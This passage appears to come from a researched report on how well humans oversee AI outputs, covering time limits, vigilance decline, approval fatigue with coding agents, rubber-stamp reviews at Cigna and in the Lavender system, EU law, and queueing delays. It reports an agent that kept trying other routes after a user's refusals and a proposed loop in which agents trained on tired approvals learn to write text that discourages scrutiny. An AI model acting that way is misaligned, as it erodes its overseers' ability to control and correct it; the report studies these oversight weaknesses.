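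Average error was smaller with AI than without it, both with the countdown (12.2 points against 15.3) and without (11.7 against 13.6). So the countdown made experts lean slightly more on an AI that generally helped them. Rosbach, Ammeling and colleagues (2024) analysed the same task in *When Two Wrongs Don't Make a Right*. They found that people gave the AI's estimate more weight when it agreed with their own mistaken one, but this bias appeared weaker under time pressure.

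Rosbach and colleagues point out that pathologists do not normally face a countdown for each image. Their time pressure comes from the number of cases they have to finish, so they can hurry through the easy ones and save time for the hard ones. A countdown forces them to spend the same time on every image.

### Limits of minutes and hours

All of these tasks take a minute or two at most. Zhi, Kumar and Lee (2026) used a longer task in *Investigating the Effects of LLM Use on Critical Thinking Under Time Constraints*. They asked 393 people to read seven documents about a company that had contaminated a town's water, and to write an essay on whether the council should accept the company's settlement offer. The documents conflicted with one another and varied in relevance and trustworthiness. Participants had either 10 or 30 minutes. In pilot tests without a limit, people took about 20 minutes.

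Some participants could use a chatbot throughout, some only in the first third of the time, some only in the last third, and some not at all. Essays earned a point for each valid argument, each reference to a document and each comment on a source's trustworthiness, and lost points for fabrications, repetition and writing errors.

With 10 minutes, people who had the chatbot only at the start scored 3.80 on average and those who had it throughout scored 3.49, compared with 2.75 for people without it. But with 30 minutes, people who began by working alone tended to write better essays than those who started with the chatbot. The extra time helped the first group a great deal and the second group little. People who started with the chatbot also remembered less of the documents than people without one, despite having plenty of time to read them.

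This suggests that extra time improves a review only if the reviewer spends it on the source material. Someone who reads the model's account first may spend the remaining time refining a judgement based on it. But the participants were writing arguments, not looking for errors, and Zhi and colleagues found no case in testing where the chatbot misrepresented a document. If the chatbot had made mistakes, the 10-minute group might have gained much less from it.

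Padmakumar, Ibrahim and colleagues (2026), in *Offloading Score*, looked at limits of hours. Forty freelance developers built small web applications with any AI tools they liked, half of them in one hour and half in four. The researchers recorded the *n* steps each developer took, used a language model to estimate the *m* steps the same work would have taken without AI, and calculated the share saved:

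(*m* − *n*) ÷ *m*.

A developer who finished in six steps instead of ten would score 0.4. The average score was 0.451 for developers given one hour and 0.308 for those given four. Developers with less time reused more of the AI's output directly and had fewer exchanges with it. Those who offloaded more tended to understand their finished code less well, although some used the AI to learn about unfamiliar parts of the task and understood the code well.

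An organization might not notice this change, because developers in both groups rated their mental effort almost the same, and the share of AI-written code they kept did not differ significantly. Padmakumar and colleagues ran the study to test their measure, on the assumption that time pressure increases reliance. The result fits that assumption but does not independently prove it.

### From short tasks to a long trace

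None of these experiments varied the time people had to audit a long reasoning trace. In the closest test, by Wen and colleagues, people judged a model's argument about a 5,000-token passage, but everyone had the same three minutes. People can see a whole alien puzzle or tissue image at once, so a time limit mainly affects how carefully they think about it. With a long trace, the limit also affects how much of it they read.

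At three minutes per thousand tokens, a reviewer with ten minutes can read about 3,300 tokens, a sixth of a 20,000-token trace. Suppose the trace contains one error, which is equally likely to be anywhere, and the reviewer notices 70% of the errors they read. The chance of catching it is then

1/6 × 0.7 ≈ 12%.

A reviewer could improve on this by going straight to the steps that matter, if they can identify them. Skimming the whole trace would cover more text, but the reviewer would presumably notice fewer of the errors in it.

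The odds are worse for an error that shows only when a reader compares two steps, such as a guess that reappears later as an established fact. The reviewer then has to read both. If each is equally likely to be anywhere in the trace, the chance of catching the error in ten minutes is

(1/6)² × 0.7 ≈ 2%.

In 20 minutes, the reviewer can read a third of the trace. The chance of catching an error in a single step doubles to about 23%, and the chance of catching one that depends on two steps quadruples to about 8%.

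## Fatigue, habitual approval and reviews that last seconds

Most experiments with time limits were short and showed participants many errors, but someone who reviews AI outputs as part of a job may see hundreds of items a day, nearly all of them fine. Attention fades over a long session, and rare errors are harder to catch than common ones, so a reviewer can miss many of the errors even without a deadline.

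### Long sessions and rare errors

Norman Mackworth measured how attention fades in *The Breakdown of Vigilance during Prolonged Visual Search* (1948), after radar operators had missed signals during the Second World War. People watched a pointer move around a dial in equal steps for two hours and had to report the few times it jumped twice as far. They missed about 15% of these jumps in the first half-hour and more than 25% in the later half-hours. Reviewing AI-generated reasoning involves more than watching a dial, so these results are only a rough guide to how fast reviewers' attention would fade.

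In *Rare items often missed in visual searches*, Wolfe, Horowitz and Kenner (2005) had people look for tools in pictures that resembled X-rays of luggage. Participants missed 7% of the tools when half the pictures contained one, 16% when a tenth did, and 30% when one in a hundred did. Later experiments by Wolfe's group suggested that people who seldom see a target demand stronger evidence before they report one, which also reduces false alarms. If reviewers who seldom see errors do the same, their overreliance on the AI would increase and their underreliance would decrease.

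Experts also miss more targets when targets are rare. In *If You Don't Find It Often, You Often Don't Find It* (2013), Evans, Birdwell and Wolfe added a set of mammograms to radiologists' ordinary screening work, where cancer is rare, and the radiologists missed 30% of the cancers in the set. When radiologists read the same set in a session where half the cases showed cancer, they missed 12%.

If reviewers of AI outputs behaved like the luggage searchers, they would miss fewer errors as a model improved, but the number missed would fall more slowly than the model's error rate. Suppose the error rate falls from 10% to 1%. In 1,000 outputs, reviewers would miss 16 of 100 errors before the improvement and 3 of 10 after it, so missed errors would fall about fivefold instead of tenfold.

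### Bainbridge's argument about practice

The psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge described a slower kind of decline in *Ironies of Automation* (1983), an essay about industrial plants and aircraft. Designers automate the tasks they can and leave people to monitor the machine and take over when it fails. Taking over requires skill, which people lose when automation keeps them from practicing. People also struggle to stay attentive while monitoring, as Mackworth's work had shown.

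Bainbridge observed that organizations often automate a decision because a computer can weigh more factors than a person, or weigh them faster. The person then cannot check in real time whether each decision is correct, only whether the results look acceptable. This problem applies directly to reviewing reasoning traces. Bainbridge also concluded that the most reliable systems may need the largest investment in training, because their operators get the least practice.

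The essay makes an argument without experimental evidence, but a later study of doctors provides some data. *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (Budzyń and colleagues, 2025) covers four Polish centres that had introduced an AI tool for spotting growths in the bowel. In examinations done without the tool, doctors found at least one adenoma, a growth that can become cancerous, in 28.4% of patients before the centres adopted it and 22.4% afterwards. The patients or the workload may also have changed, so the AI may not have caused the whole drop.

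### The case against current agent designs

Mitchell and colleagues apply Bainbridge's argument to AI agents, models that carry out multi-step tasks such as editing files or buying goods. They argue that current agents wear down the people who oversee them. The user has to pursue a goal while judging the agent's steps, and traces, plans and tool calls arrive faster than anyone can read them. Repeated requests for permission lead to approval fatigue, in which people stop paying close attention to what they approve. People who hand over the work also practice it less, so they become worse at noticing when the agent goes wrong.

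They then describe a possible feedback loop through training. Developers may treat a user's approval as a sign of success. If tired users approve whatever is fluent and easy to skim, training on those approvals would produce agents that write more text of that kind, and users would scrutinize it even less.

*AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* is a position paper with no new data, and the evidence for its claims varies.

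| Claim | Evidence behind it |
|---|---|
| People accept wrong suggestions and stay close to an answer they see first | Controlled experiments, mostly on single decisions |
| Using AI weakens the thinking that oversight needs | Studies of other tasks, including brain recordings of people writing essays with AI |
| Overseeing agents is tedious and hard to sustain | Studies of developers, plus personal accounts that include a blog post and an anonymous Reddit post |
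| Approvals by tired users train agents to discourage scrutiny | A proposed mechanism, without a measurement in a deployed agent |

Wen and colleagues' experiment supports part of the loop, because training on human approval made wrong answers more convincing. But it did not involve tired reviewers or agents. Testing the central claim, that overseeing an agent makes a person worse at overseeing, would require measuring how well the same people catch errors before and after months of the work.

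The remedies fall into six groups:

- **Strategic friction.** Users record their own view before they see the agent's, or answer a question such as what evidence would change their mind. The agent waits for an explicit check before a consequential step.
- **Decision design.** The agent acts freely within set limits and presents related actions together, so that people spend their attention on choices that need judgement.
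- **Behavioral monitoring.** An organization tracks whether reviews get shorter while approval rates stay the same. It also plants known errors, called canaries, to see whether reviewers catch them.
- **Training.** Reviewers regularly do the underlying task without AI and learn to notice when their attention is slipping.
- **Workload.** Breaks, rotations and shifts limit how long one person reviews.
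- **Role design.** Reviewers have the right expertise, don't benefit from approving the output and have no targets for volume.

Canaries, or deliberately planted errors, seem the most useful of these because they let an organization measure the share of errors that reviewers catch, which it can't learn from ordinary work. They also make errors less rare. If one output in 100 is wrong and the organization plants four more errors per 100, reviewers meet an error about once in 20 items. However, reviewers spend time on the fake mistakes, and Mitchell and colleagues warn that any such monitoring can turn into workplace surveillance.

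They consider the objection that people will adapt to agents, as they did to search engines. They reply that a search engine returns documents to evaluate, whereas an agent asks the user to authorize actions in a plan already under way. The available usage data partly support the objection, though. *From Delegation to Action Approval* (Wu, Wermke et al., 2026) cites records from millions of sessions with Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, in which experienced users turned on automatic approval more often but also interrupted the agent more often. Some of them may have stopped reading every request and started watching for signs of trouble.

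### How often people approve an agent's requests

Claude Code can ask for permission before it runs a command or changes a file. According to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026), users approve 97% of these requests. A quarter of interactive sessions start with the requests switched off.

A 97% approval rate does not show that people are inattentive, because most requests are probably harmless. If 10 of 1,000 requests are dangerous, an attentive user and an inattentive one could have the same approval rate.

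| | Attentive user | Inattentive user |
|---|---|---|
| Dangerous requests rejected | 10 of 10 | 1 of 10 |
| Safe requests rejected | 20 of 990 | 29 of 990 |
| All requests approved | 970 of 1,000 (97%) | 970 of 1,000 (97%) |

Anthropic points out that users reject 39% of the plans Claude presents, so they do object in other situations. But a person may reject a plan because they would prefer a different one, and few people have preferences about routine commands. Better evidence would come from planting dangerous requests, checking whether approval falls as the risk rises, comparing the time spent on each request with the time needed to read it, and counting how many approved actions later caused harm.

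Anthropic had 1,053 paid testers work on coding tasks and, partway through each session, replaced the text of one permission request with a clearly dangerous command. Only 143 testers (13.6%) rejected it. An automated classifier blocked 89% of the same commands, so the text usually contained enough information to reveal the danger. Testers rejected about 17% of dangerous commands early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more requests.

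This is the most direct evidence that people approve agents' actions out of habit, but it comes from a company explaining why it had replaced manual approval with its own classifier. The testers worked in an environment built for the study, where a bad command could not damage anything of theirs. Each tester saw only one dangerous command, so the fall from 17% to 5% compares different people, and those who reached 50 requests may have been faster clickers from the start. The post also doesn't report how often testers or the classifier rejected safe commands, so it provides no evidence about underreliance.

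Other data suggest that care in one kind of review does not carry over to another. Wu and colleagues surveyed 203 developers who use coding agents. Among those who said they carefully reviewed most or all of the generated code, 61% also said they often approved at least one type of action without close review. Developers who knew of security incidents or worrying practices did this more often than those who didn't. These are self-reports from volunteers, but respondents had little reason to exaggerate their carelessness.

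Sometimes closer reading would not help, because the request doesn't contain the relevant facts. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) analyzed 290 reports of problems with agents and files, and found that user review contributed to 105 of them. In 80 cases users had switched on automatic approval, and in 31 the request was uninformative (some reports fell into both groups). One request was to run "python3 setup.py", which looks routine but runs whatever code is in the script, and the request did not show the script.

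In *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026), an interviewee described an agent that kept trying other approaches after several refusals, so the interviewee could no longer tell whether it respected the intended limit. According to the same study, repeated approval may reflect habit, fatigue or a need to keep moving rather than growing trust.

### Changes over months

*Habituation at the Gate* (Yu, Jia and colleagues, 2026) followed 400 people who repeatedly reviewed code that AI agents had submitted to public software projects. The approval rate rose from 30.1% in the earlier half of each person's reviews to 36.8% in the later half. The average number of comments on specific lines fell from 1.01 per review in the first tenth of reviews to 0.79 in the last tenth. Approval of human-written code in the same projects declined over roughly the same months, so reviewers were not becoming more lenient about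 everything.

Yu and colleagues favor habituation as the explanation, because reviewers whose approval rates rose most also cut their comments most (a correlation of −0.56). But reviewers would be expected to comment less on code they approve, since they find fewer faults in it. The same correlation would appear if the agents had improved and reviewers had noticed. All the agents received updates during the period, and the study did not measure code quality. The typical wait for a review rose from 3.9 to 13.5 hours, but this includes time in the queue, so it does not show how long anyone spent reading.

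In *Looks Fine to Me*, Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues (2026) measured quality, which Yu and colleagues did not. They gave 36 people programming tasks with an agent that sometimes produced correct code, sometimes a visible failure and sometimes a silent defect that passed the available checks. Participants readily noticed the visible failures but often missed the silent defects, even when they were highly confident. Some ran only generic checks, and others saw evidence of the defect but misread it. In earlier interviews, one user said they checked less after the agent did well: "Once I know it is doing a good job, then I become mindless."

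### Mental fatigue from supervising AI

Careful reviewers can also get tired. BCG's *When Using AI Leads to "Brain Fry"* (2026) reports a survey of 1,488 full-time workers in the United States by researchers from BCG and the University of California, Riverside. They use "brain fry" to mean mental fatigue from using or overseeing AI tools beyond one's cognitive capacity. According to Axios' *AI overuse could spark "brain fry," new research finds* (2026), 14% of the workers who used AI said they had experienced it, and those overseeing several tools or agents were most at risk. The rate was 18% in software engineering and about 9% among managers, according to ITPro.

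The differences linked to oversight itself were modest. *Harvard Study Finds 'AI Brain Fry' Affecting 14% of Heavy AI Users*, a summary by Particle.news, reports that people whose work involved a high degree of AI oversight had 14% more mental effort, 12% more mental fatigue and 19% greater information overload. These figures are self-reported, and the survey did not test whether people caught fewer errors. People who oversee several agents may also have had more demanding jobs to begin with. Wu and colleagues found similarly mixed results, with most developers saying agents had lightened their workload but many still finding supervision mentally demanding.

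### Cigna's claim denials

Some reviews last only seconds because of how an organization has designed the work. In 2023 ProPublica and The Capitol Forum reported on PxDx, a system at the US health insurer Cigna that compares the diagnosis on a claim with a list of diagnoses for which Cigna considers the treatment necessary. If they don't match, the system marks the claim for denial and a company doctor signs the denial. According to internal records, doctors denied more than 300,000 claims this way over two months in 2022, spending an average of 1.2 seconds on each.

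At that rate, all 300,000 denials took about 100 hours. At five minutes each, they would have taken 25,000 hours, or two months of full-time work for about 75 doctors. One doctor denied 121,000 claims in the first two months of 2022, which leaves about ten seconds per claim even if the doctor worked 40-hour weeks and did nothing else.

Former Cigna employees said that the company's doctors signed denials in batches without seeing patients' records. "It takes all of 10 seconds to do 50 at a time," one former Cigna doctor said. More attention would have achieved little, because the doctors had nothing to check the software's decisions against. In one case, Cigna refused to pay $350 for a vitamin D test that had confirmed a deficiency. Seven months after the test, an outside doctor who read the patient's record found that it had been justified. Cigna expected only 5% of patients to appeal such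 denials, so it would seldom have learned which ones were wrong.

Cigna told ProPublica that its reporting was "biased and incomplete", and that it was incorrect to say PxDx lets doctors reject claims without examining them. In a longer reply, Cigna said that the process covers about 50 low-cost tests and procedures, pays 94% of the claims automatically and applies only after treatment. It said that medical directors review the claims where codes don't match, that doctors can resubmit a claim with a different code, and that PxDx is simple sorting that uses no algorithms or AI. Software that matches codes by fixed rules is an algorithm in the ordinary sense, though it is not a language model. The 94% figure covers claims that Cigna pays automatically, while the complaint is about the claims it denied.

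Many US states require a company doctor to review a claim before an insurer denies it on medical grounds. California's rules call for a "thorough, fair and objective investigation". Maryland's insurance regulator told ProPublica that doctors who rubber-stamped the software's output would have difficulty meeting the state's requirements.

Patients have sued Cigna in federal court in California. In March 2025 the judge let some claims proceed, including one that Cigna had breached its duty to have a medical director assess whether treatment was necessary, Courthouse News reported. The judge also accepted Cigna's evidence that three plaintiffs' denials had not gone through PxDx, according to InsuranceNewsNet's *California Judge gives Cigna a (partial) win in improper claim denial lawsuit*. The two sides' *Joint Stipulation and Proposed Order to Extend Deadlines* (2026) shows that they were still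 gathering evidence in August 2026 and that the court had scheduled a trial for 30 November 2027. No court has yet decided whether a 1.2-second review met Cigna's obligations.

### The Lavender targeting system

The journalist Yuval Abraham reported in +972 Magazine in April 2024 that the Israeli army had used an AI system called Lavender to mark people in Gaza as suspected militants. One source said they spent about "20 seconds" on each target before authorizing a bombing, only to confirm that the target was male (quoted in Longreads, 2024). Early in the war, officers did not have to check why the system had chosen someone or examine the raw intelligence. The list reportedly reached 37,000 people at one point, and the sources said the army knew the system was only about 90% accurate (Fortune, 2024).

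If that accuracy applied to the whole list, about 3,700 people on it would not have been militants. Checking a target's sex could remove women marked by mistake but not men, however long the check took. Reviewing 37,000 names at twenty seconds each would take about 206 hours. At ten minutes each, it would take about 6,200 hours, roughly a month's work for 39 analysts, and a proper investigation could take far longer.

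The Israeli army (IDF) replied that it directs its strikes only at military targets. It described Lavender as a database for cross-referencing intelligence, not a list of people approved for attack. According to The Conversation, it also said that analysts must conduct "independent examinations" to verify that each target meets the definitions in international law. That requirement does not show how long analysts spent on the examinations in practice. But the sources are anonymous, Fortune could not verify their accounts, and *The Israel Defense Forces' Use of AI in Gaza*, published by the British defence research institute RUSI, notes that nobody can fully judge the reports without access to the army's systems. The evidence for Cigna's 1.2 seconds is stronger because it comes from company records.

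### What the law requires of a reviewer

Article 14 of the European Union's AI Act requires developers to design high-risk AI systems so that people can oversee them effectively. High-risk uses include assessing people's creditworthiness and screening job applicants. Overseers must be able to understand the system's limits, stay aware of automation bias (the tendency to rely too much on a machine's output), interpret the output correctly, and override or stop the system. Under Article 26, organizations that use such a system must assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority.

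These duties were due to apply from 2 August 2026, but amendments that year postponed them to 2 December 2027 for the high-risk uses the Act lists, and to 2 August 2028 for AI in products that EU safety law already regulates, such as medical devices. Article 14 therefore does not bind anyone yet, and it will not cover Lavender even when it applies, because the Act excludes military systems. The law of armed conflict instead requires attackers to do everything feasible to verify that a target is military.

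An older EU law, the General Data Protection Regulation, already limits decisions based solely on automated processing that significantly affect a person. In December 2023 the EU's Court of Justice applied it in a case about SCHUFA, a German credit agency. A bank had refused a woman a loan after SCHUFA supplied a score for how likely she was to repay debts. SCHUFA argued that it had only supplied a number and that the bank had made the decision. The court held that producing the score is itself an automated decision if the lender "draws strongly" on it, because otherwise people could lose legal protection whenever one company calculated a score and another acted on it.

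The ruling suggests that having a person approve a decision doesn't make it a human one if they nearly always follow the machine. But the court did not specify how much reliance counts as strong, or rule on a reviewer who approves outputs within one organization. Guidelines from Europe's data protection authorities address that situation more directly, and require meaningful oversight by someone who considers all the relevant data and has the authority and competence to change the decision. A doctor who signed denials without seeing the patient's file would not meet that standard, though the standard doesn't apply to Cigna's American claims.

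None of these rules sets a minimum review time. The AI Act comes closest to a measurable requirement. When a system identifies someone remotely from their face or other physical traits, two competent people must separately confirm the match before anyone acts on it, with some exceptions for police and border authorities. A minimum time would be easier to enforce than "effective" oversight, but a reviewer could satisfy it by leaving a page open. It also wouldn't help a reviewer who sees only the system's conclusion.

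## How review time delays feedback

A reviewer who spends ten minutes on each output can complete six reviews an hour. A model can produce outputs much faster than that, so a queue forms. An error stays uncorrected while its output is in the queue, and that wait can be many times longer than the review.

### From minutes to hours

Queueing theory, the mathematics of waiting lines, offers a simple estimate of the delay. The average time in hours from an output's arrival to the reviewer's verdict is

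1 ÷ (capacity − arrivals),

where capacity is the number of outputs the reviewer can check per hour and arrivals is the average number that come in per hour. The last column of the table multiplies the arrivals per hour by the delay, which gives the average number of further outputs that arrive before the verdict.

| Minutes per review | Arrivals per hour | Share of time the reviewer is busy | Average time to verdict | Outputs that arrive meanwhile |
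|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 4 | 67% | 30 minutes | 2 |
| 10 | 5 | 83% | 1 hour | 5 |
| 10 | 5.7 | 95% | 3 hours 20 minutes | 19 |
| 10 | 7 | 100% | grows without limit | grows without limit |
| 8 | 5.7 | 76% | 33 minutes | 3 |

Raising arrivals from 5 to 5.7 outputs an hour adds 14% to the workload but more than triples the delay. At 7 an hour, the backlog grows by about one output an hour, so after a 40-hour week about 40 outputs are waiting, which is nearly seven hours of work.

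Small savings in review time can have equally large effects. At 5.7 arrivals an hour, cutting each review from ten minutes to eight reduces the delay from 3 hours 20 minutes to 33 minutes. At four arrivals an hour, the same cut saves only 13 minutes, because the average wait before a review starts is already only 20 minutes.

The formula rests on several assumptions:

- One reviewer takes outputs one at a time, in the order they arrive.
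- Outputs arrive at random and independently of one another, at a steady average rate.
- Review times also vary at random, with many short reviews and a few very long ones.
- The reviewer does nothing else, nobody withdraws an output, and the queue has had time to settle.

Outputs wait because arrival and review times vary. If an output arrived exactly every 10.5 minutes and each review took exactly ten, none would wait. In practice, several arrive close together, and a reviewer who is busy 95% of the time has few gaps to catch up.

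Uneven review times make the delay worse. If arrivals are random but review times can follow any pattern, the average wait before a review starts is

*λ* × *E* ÷ (2 × (1 − *ρ*)),

where *λ* is the number of arrivals per minute, *E* the average of the squared review times and *ρ* the share of time the reviewer is busy. At 5.7 arrivals an hour, reviews of exactly ten minutes give an average time to verdict of 1 hour 45 minutes. If nine reviews in ten take five minutes and the tenth takes 55, the average review still lasts ten minutes, but the time to verdict rises to about 5 hours 20 minutes. Reasoning traces vary greatly in length, so one very long trace can hold up many short ones.

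The delay can be shorter or longer if other assumptions don't hold. If two reviewers shared one queue with twice the arrivals, the delay would fall from 3 hours 20 minutes to about 1 hour 43 minutes, because neither would sit idle while the other had a backlog. A reviewer who starts with an empty queue would also see shorter delays at first, since a queue this busy takes weeks to grow to its long-run average length. But outputs left at the end of the day wait overnight, which adds hours that the formula doesn't count.

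Rejected outputs usually come back for another review. Suppose five new outputs arrive per hour and the reviewer sends back one in ten for revision. The reviewer then has about 5.6 reviews to do per hour, and the average time an output spends in the queue and under review rises from one hour to two and a half. A reviewer who catches more errors therefore has a longer queue, at least until the corrections improve the system.

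### Why faster generation helps little

Suppose a model takes 10 minutes to produce an output and the verdict takes another 60, including the wait. If the model can start the next version only after the verdict, each cycle lasts 70 minutes. When generation becomes *k* times faster, the whole cycle becomes

70 ÷ (10/*k* + 60)

times faster. Computer engineers know this limit as Amdahl's law.

| Change | Generation | Time to verdict | Whole cycle | Speed compared with the start |
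|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 10 minutes | 60 minutes | 70 minutes | 1 |
| Generation ten times faster | 1 minute | 60 minutes | 61 minutes | 1.15 |
| Instant generation | 0 minutes | 60 minutes | 60 minutes | 1.17 |
| Verdict in half the time | 10 minutes | 30 minutes | 40 minutes | 1.75 |
| Generation ten times faster, and arrivals rise from 5 to 5.7 an hour | 1 minute | 200 minutes | 201 minutes | 0.35 |

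Even instant generation would make the cycle only 1.17 times faster. Halving the time to verdict would speed it up much more, and at five arrivals an hour, that would only require cutting the time per review from ten minutes to about 8.6.

The last row shows how faster generation can slow the cycle. People who can get an output in one minute instead of ten are likely to ask for more outputs. If that adds even 14% to the reviewer's workload, each cycle takes almost three times as long.

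### What a late verdict costs

Suppose an agent processes a firm's invoices and, like the model in the earlier example, assumes that February 2028 has 28 days. If the verdict on the first invoice takes 3 hours 20 minutes, an average of 19 more invoices arrive in the meantime. Any whose payment period includes the end of that February could have the same mistake. If the verdict takes 33 minutes, about three more invoices arrive.

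An error can also spread to later work that depends on it. If the agent uses the wrong payment date to plan how much the firm needs to borrow, someone has to correct the borrowing plan too.

The agent could instead wait for each verdict before continuing, but it would then lose 200 minutes on every output. Suppose it spends that time on work that depends on the output, and 5% of outputs are wrong. It then wastes 200 minutes of work on one output in 20, an average of ten minutes per output. Carrying on therefore wastes much less time, as long as the reviewer catches the error and someone can easily undo the work. Carrying on is a poor choice when the next step is to send a payment or delete a file.

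### Anthropic's study of its own workforce

Anthropic's staff use AI agents so heavily that the company can measure some of these effects. In *How employment is changing at Anthropic*, Wilmers, Catipon and colleagues (2026) combined employment records, usage data, surveys and 17 interviews, and concluded that human attention had become the bottleneck for what agents produce.

By August 2026, the agents that employees direct were working six hours for every hour employees worked. In research teams the ratio was 19 to 1, according to Park (2026), in *Anthropic 사내 고용 변화*, a Korean summary of the report. Token Runner's *The Missing Junior* (2026) explains that the calculation assumes a 40-hour week for each employee and leaves out any wait longer than 30 minutes, so shorter waits may count as agent hours. The total also includes helper agents that run in parallel. The ratio therefore measures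 how much agents run, and is a much weaker measure of how much work reaches a reviewer.

Employees also spend more of their sessions managing agents. Wilmers and colleagues call this "meta-work", and it includes writing instructions for agents, having one agent review another and building tools to monitor them. Its share of interactive sessions rose from 10% in autumn 2025 to 22% in spring 2026. An automated classifier produced these figures from one-line summaries of 2,000 chats. The share of working time spent on meta-work could be quite different.

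Wilmers and colleagues also estimated how long employees would need to read everything their agents write in a week. *Anthropic and the changing nature of work* (Hochstein, 2026) lists the results by department. The token counts in the table are calculated from the hours, at three minutes per thousand tokens.

| Department | Hours to read one week's output | Share of a 40-hour week | Tokens per person |
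|---|---|---|---|
| Marketing and communications | 12 | 30% | 240,000 |
| Legal, policy and trust | 26 | 65% | 520,000 |
| Finance and accounting | 43 | 108% | 860,000 |
| Engineering and research | 424 | 1,060% | 8.5 million |

A week has 168 hours, so an engineer could not read all of their agents' output even without sleeping. Keeping up with one engineer's agents would take more than ten people reading full time. These estimates assume a single reading at ordinary speed, with no checking. The engineering figure is the least certain because much of that output is presumably code, which people don't read at 250 words per minute.

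*‘An army of Claudes, with every one asking for my attention’* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026) reports that agents spent about 80% of the time in interactive sessions waiting for a person. However, the article's one-line description gives the figure as a share of session delays, not of total session time. If delays took up a tenth of a session, 80% of them would be only 8% of the session.

The figure should be read as a share of elapsed time. Park gives it as a share of interactive session time, as does Dominguez (2026) in *The Agent Workforce Kit*. This reading also fits Hochstein's observation that agents wait longer than they work. If a session is 80% waiting, making the agent ten times faster would shorten the session by only 18%.

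### Idle agents and unread output

Hochstein points out that Wilmers and colleagues don't discuss whether keeping agents busy matters to the business, and it may not. Suppose an engineer oversees ten agents in turn and spends six minutes on each, so every agent gets attention once an hour. If an agent then works for 12 minutes, it spends the other 48 minutes, or 80% of the hour, waiting for the engineer's input. The engineer is busy the whole time, so this arrangement makes sense if an agent's hour costs much less than an engineer's.

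Each finished output waits 42 minutes before the engineer looks at it. The delay hardly matters for a routine test, but it matters if an agent has found a serious fault in a live system. Agents are bad at showing which outputs are urgent. One Anthropic engineer compared them to children, where one wants a juice box opened as urgently as another wants help with a bleeding finger.

Reliable signals of urgency would let reviewers reach urgent outputs much sooner. Suppose one output in ten is urgent in the queue with 5.7 arrivals an hour, and the reviewer always takes those next. The average time to verdict for urgent outputs falls from 3 hours 20 minutes to about 20 minutes, while the average for the rest rises to about 3 hours 40 minutes. The benefit disappears if agents mark everything as urgent.

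No one needs to read everything an agent writes. Much of it is intermediate steps, and an engineer can run a program's tests without reading every line. Employees also consider how hard the output will be to check when they choose tasks. For *How AI is transforming work at Anthropic*, Anthropic (2025) surveyed 132 of its engineers and researchers and interviewed 53 of them. One praised Claude for "everything where validation effort isn't large in comparison to creation effort." More than half of those surveyed said they could fully delegate no more than 20% of their work.

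In the newer study, Wilmers and colleagues found no sign that unread output had made the code worse. They compared code that agents wrote with code that the same employees wrote by hand, in the same month and the same part of the codebase. Engineers deleted or reversed both at about the same rate within 90 days. But people reverse a change only after noticing a problem, so this comparison would miss silent defects. Employees may also have read the agents' most important code carefully before accepting it.

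An engineer who spends ten hours a week reading can cover about 2.4% of output that would take 424 hours to read. That may be enough if the engineer can tell which 2.4% to read. These reading times make complete review impossible in engineering, but they don't establish how much review is necessary.

### Evidence from outside Anthropic

Anthropic sells the agents it studied, and its employees are unusually skilled at using them. Evidence from other organizations is less dramatic but suggests a similar problem.

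In 2025 METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, ran a randomized trial with 16 experienced developers who completed 246 tasks on software projects they knew well. They took 19% longer when they could use AI, although they believed afterwards that it had made them about 20% faster. Reviewing and cleaning up the AI's output took about 9% of their time. At those rates, a task that would take 100 minutes without AI would take 119 minutes with it, including about 11 minutes of review and cleanup, so review could explain only part of the slowdown.

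METR's 2026 follow-up was more favorable to AI, though the measured gains were still much smaller than the ones developers reported. Many developers no longer wanted to do some tasks without AI, so the comparison may have left out the work where AI helped most. The tools and the developers' habits have changed since 2025, and the 19% slowdown is no longer a good estimate of AI's effect on coding speed. The original trial is still evidence that people can overlook the time they spend prompting, waiting and checking. Some employees in Anthropic's 2025 survey also said that tasks took longer with Claude, partly because they had to understand code they hadn't written.

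Code review involved long waits even before AI agents. *Modern Code Review* (Sadowski, Söderberg and colleagues, 2018) found that developers at Google spent an average of about three hours a week reviewing each other's changes, yet the median change took almost four hours to get through review. The developers had other work, so a change could wait for hours even though there was enough reviewing time overall. The simple formula assumes a reviewer who does nothing else, so it would underestimate such delays.

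Faros AI, which sells software for monitoring engineering teams, reported in 2025 that teams with high AI adoption merged 98% more code changes and took 91% longer to review them. Reviewers must have had time to spare or spent less time on each change, because nearly doubling the number of changes would otherwise have produced a backlog that kept growing. Teams that adopt AI heavily may also differ in other ways, so the comparison doesn't show that AI caused the longer reviews.

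Small increases in workload could explain some of the longest delays. In Yu and colleagues' study of agent-written code, the typical wait for a review rose from 3.9 to 13.5 hours. Under the simple formula, a reviewer who can check six changes an hour would see that rise if arrivals increased by about 3%, from 5.74 to 5.93 an hour. The real reviewers probably differed from the model in many ways, and some may have given agents' code a lower priority. Still, the longer wait alone doesn't show that reviewers became careless or that their workload tripled.

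People also seem to find it hard to direct several agents at once. *Measuring AI Agent Concurrency*, by the software company Jellyfish, reports that users spent over 80% of their active time on a single agent. Even those who regularly ran four or more had that many active for only 3.9% of their time, and mostly switched between them.

Science has a similar bottleneck, although reading is only part of it. *AI in Science* (Codreanu et al., 2026), a study by Google, Google DeepMind and MIT FutureTech, surveyed 637 scientists in the United States and the United Kingdom. They said AI saved them an average of nearly seven hours a week. About 41% said their backlog of untested hypotheses had grown, while about 25% said it had shrunk. Codreanu and colleagues conclude that when AI speeds up the early stages of research, the bottleneck moves to later stages such as testing and checking.

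These are scientists' own estimates. A longer list of hypotheses may benefit a laboratory that tests its best ideas first, because it has more to choose from. But reading the reasoning behind the hypotheses more quickly would not clear this backlog, because each experiment can still take months.

### A theory of scarce verification

*Some Simple Economics of AGI* (Catalini, Hui and Wu, 2026) extends the bottleneck argument to the whole economy. In its model, the cost of automating a task falls quickly as computing power and recorded knowledge grow. The cost of verifying the result falls much less, because verification requires human time and experience, and people sometimes have to wait to see how a decision turns out. The gap between what agents can do and what people can afford to check therefore widens.

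They divide work into four zones:

| | People can afford to verify | People can't afford to verify |
|---|---|---|
| **Cheap to automate** | Safe Industrial Zone | Runaway Risk Zone |
| **Hard to automate** | Human Artisan Zone | Pure Tacit Zone |

On this account, chatbots, image generators and tools that write short pieces of code spread early because people could check the results in seconds. Agents now take on longer tasks that are much harder to check. Competition still rewards companies for using agents, so more work moves into the Runaway Risk Zone.

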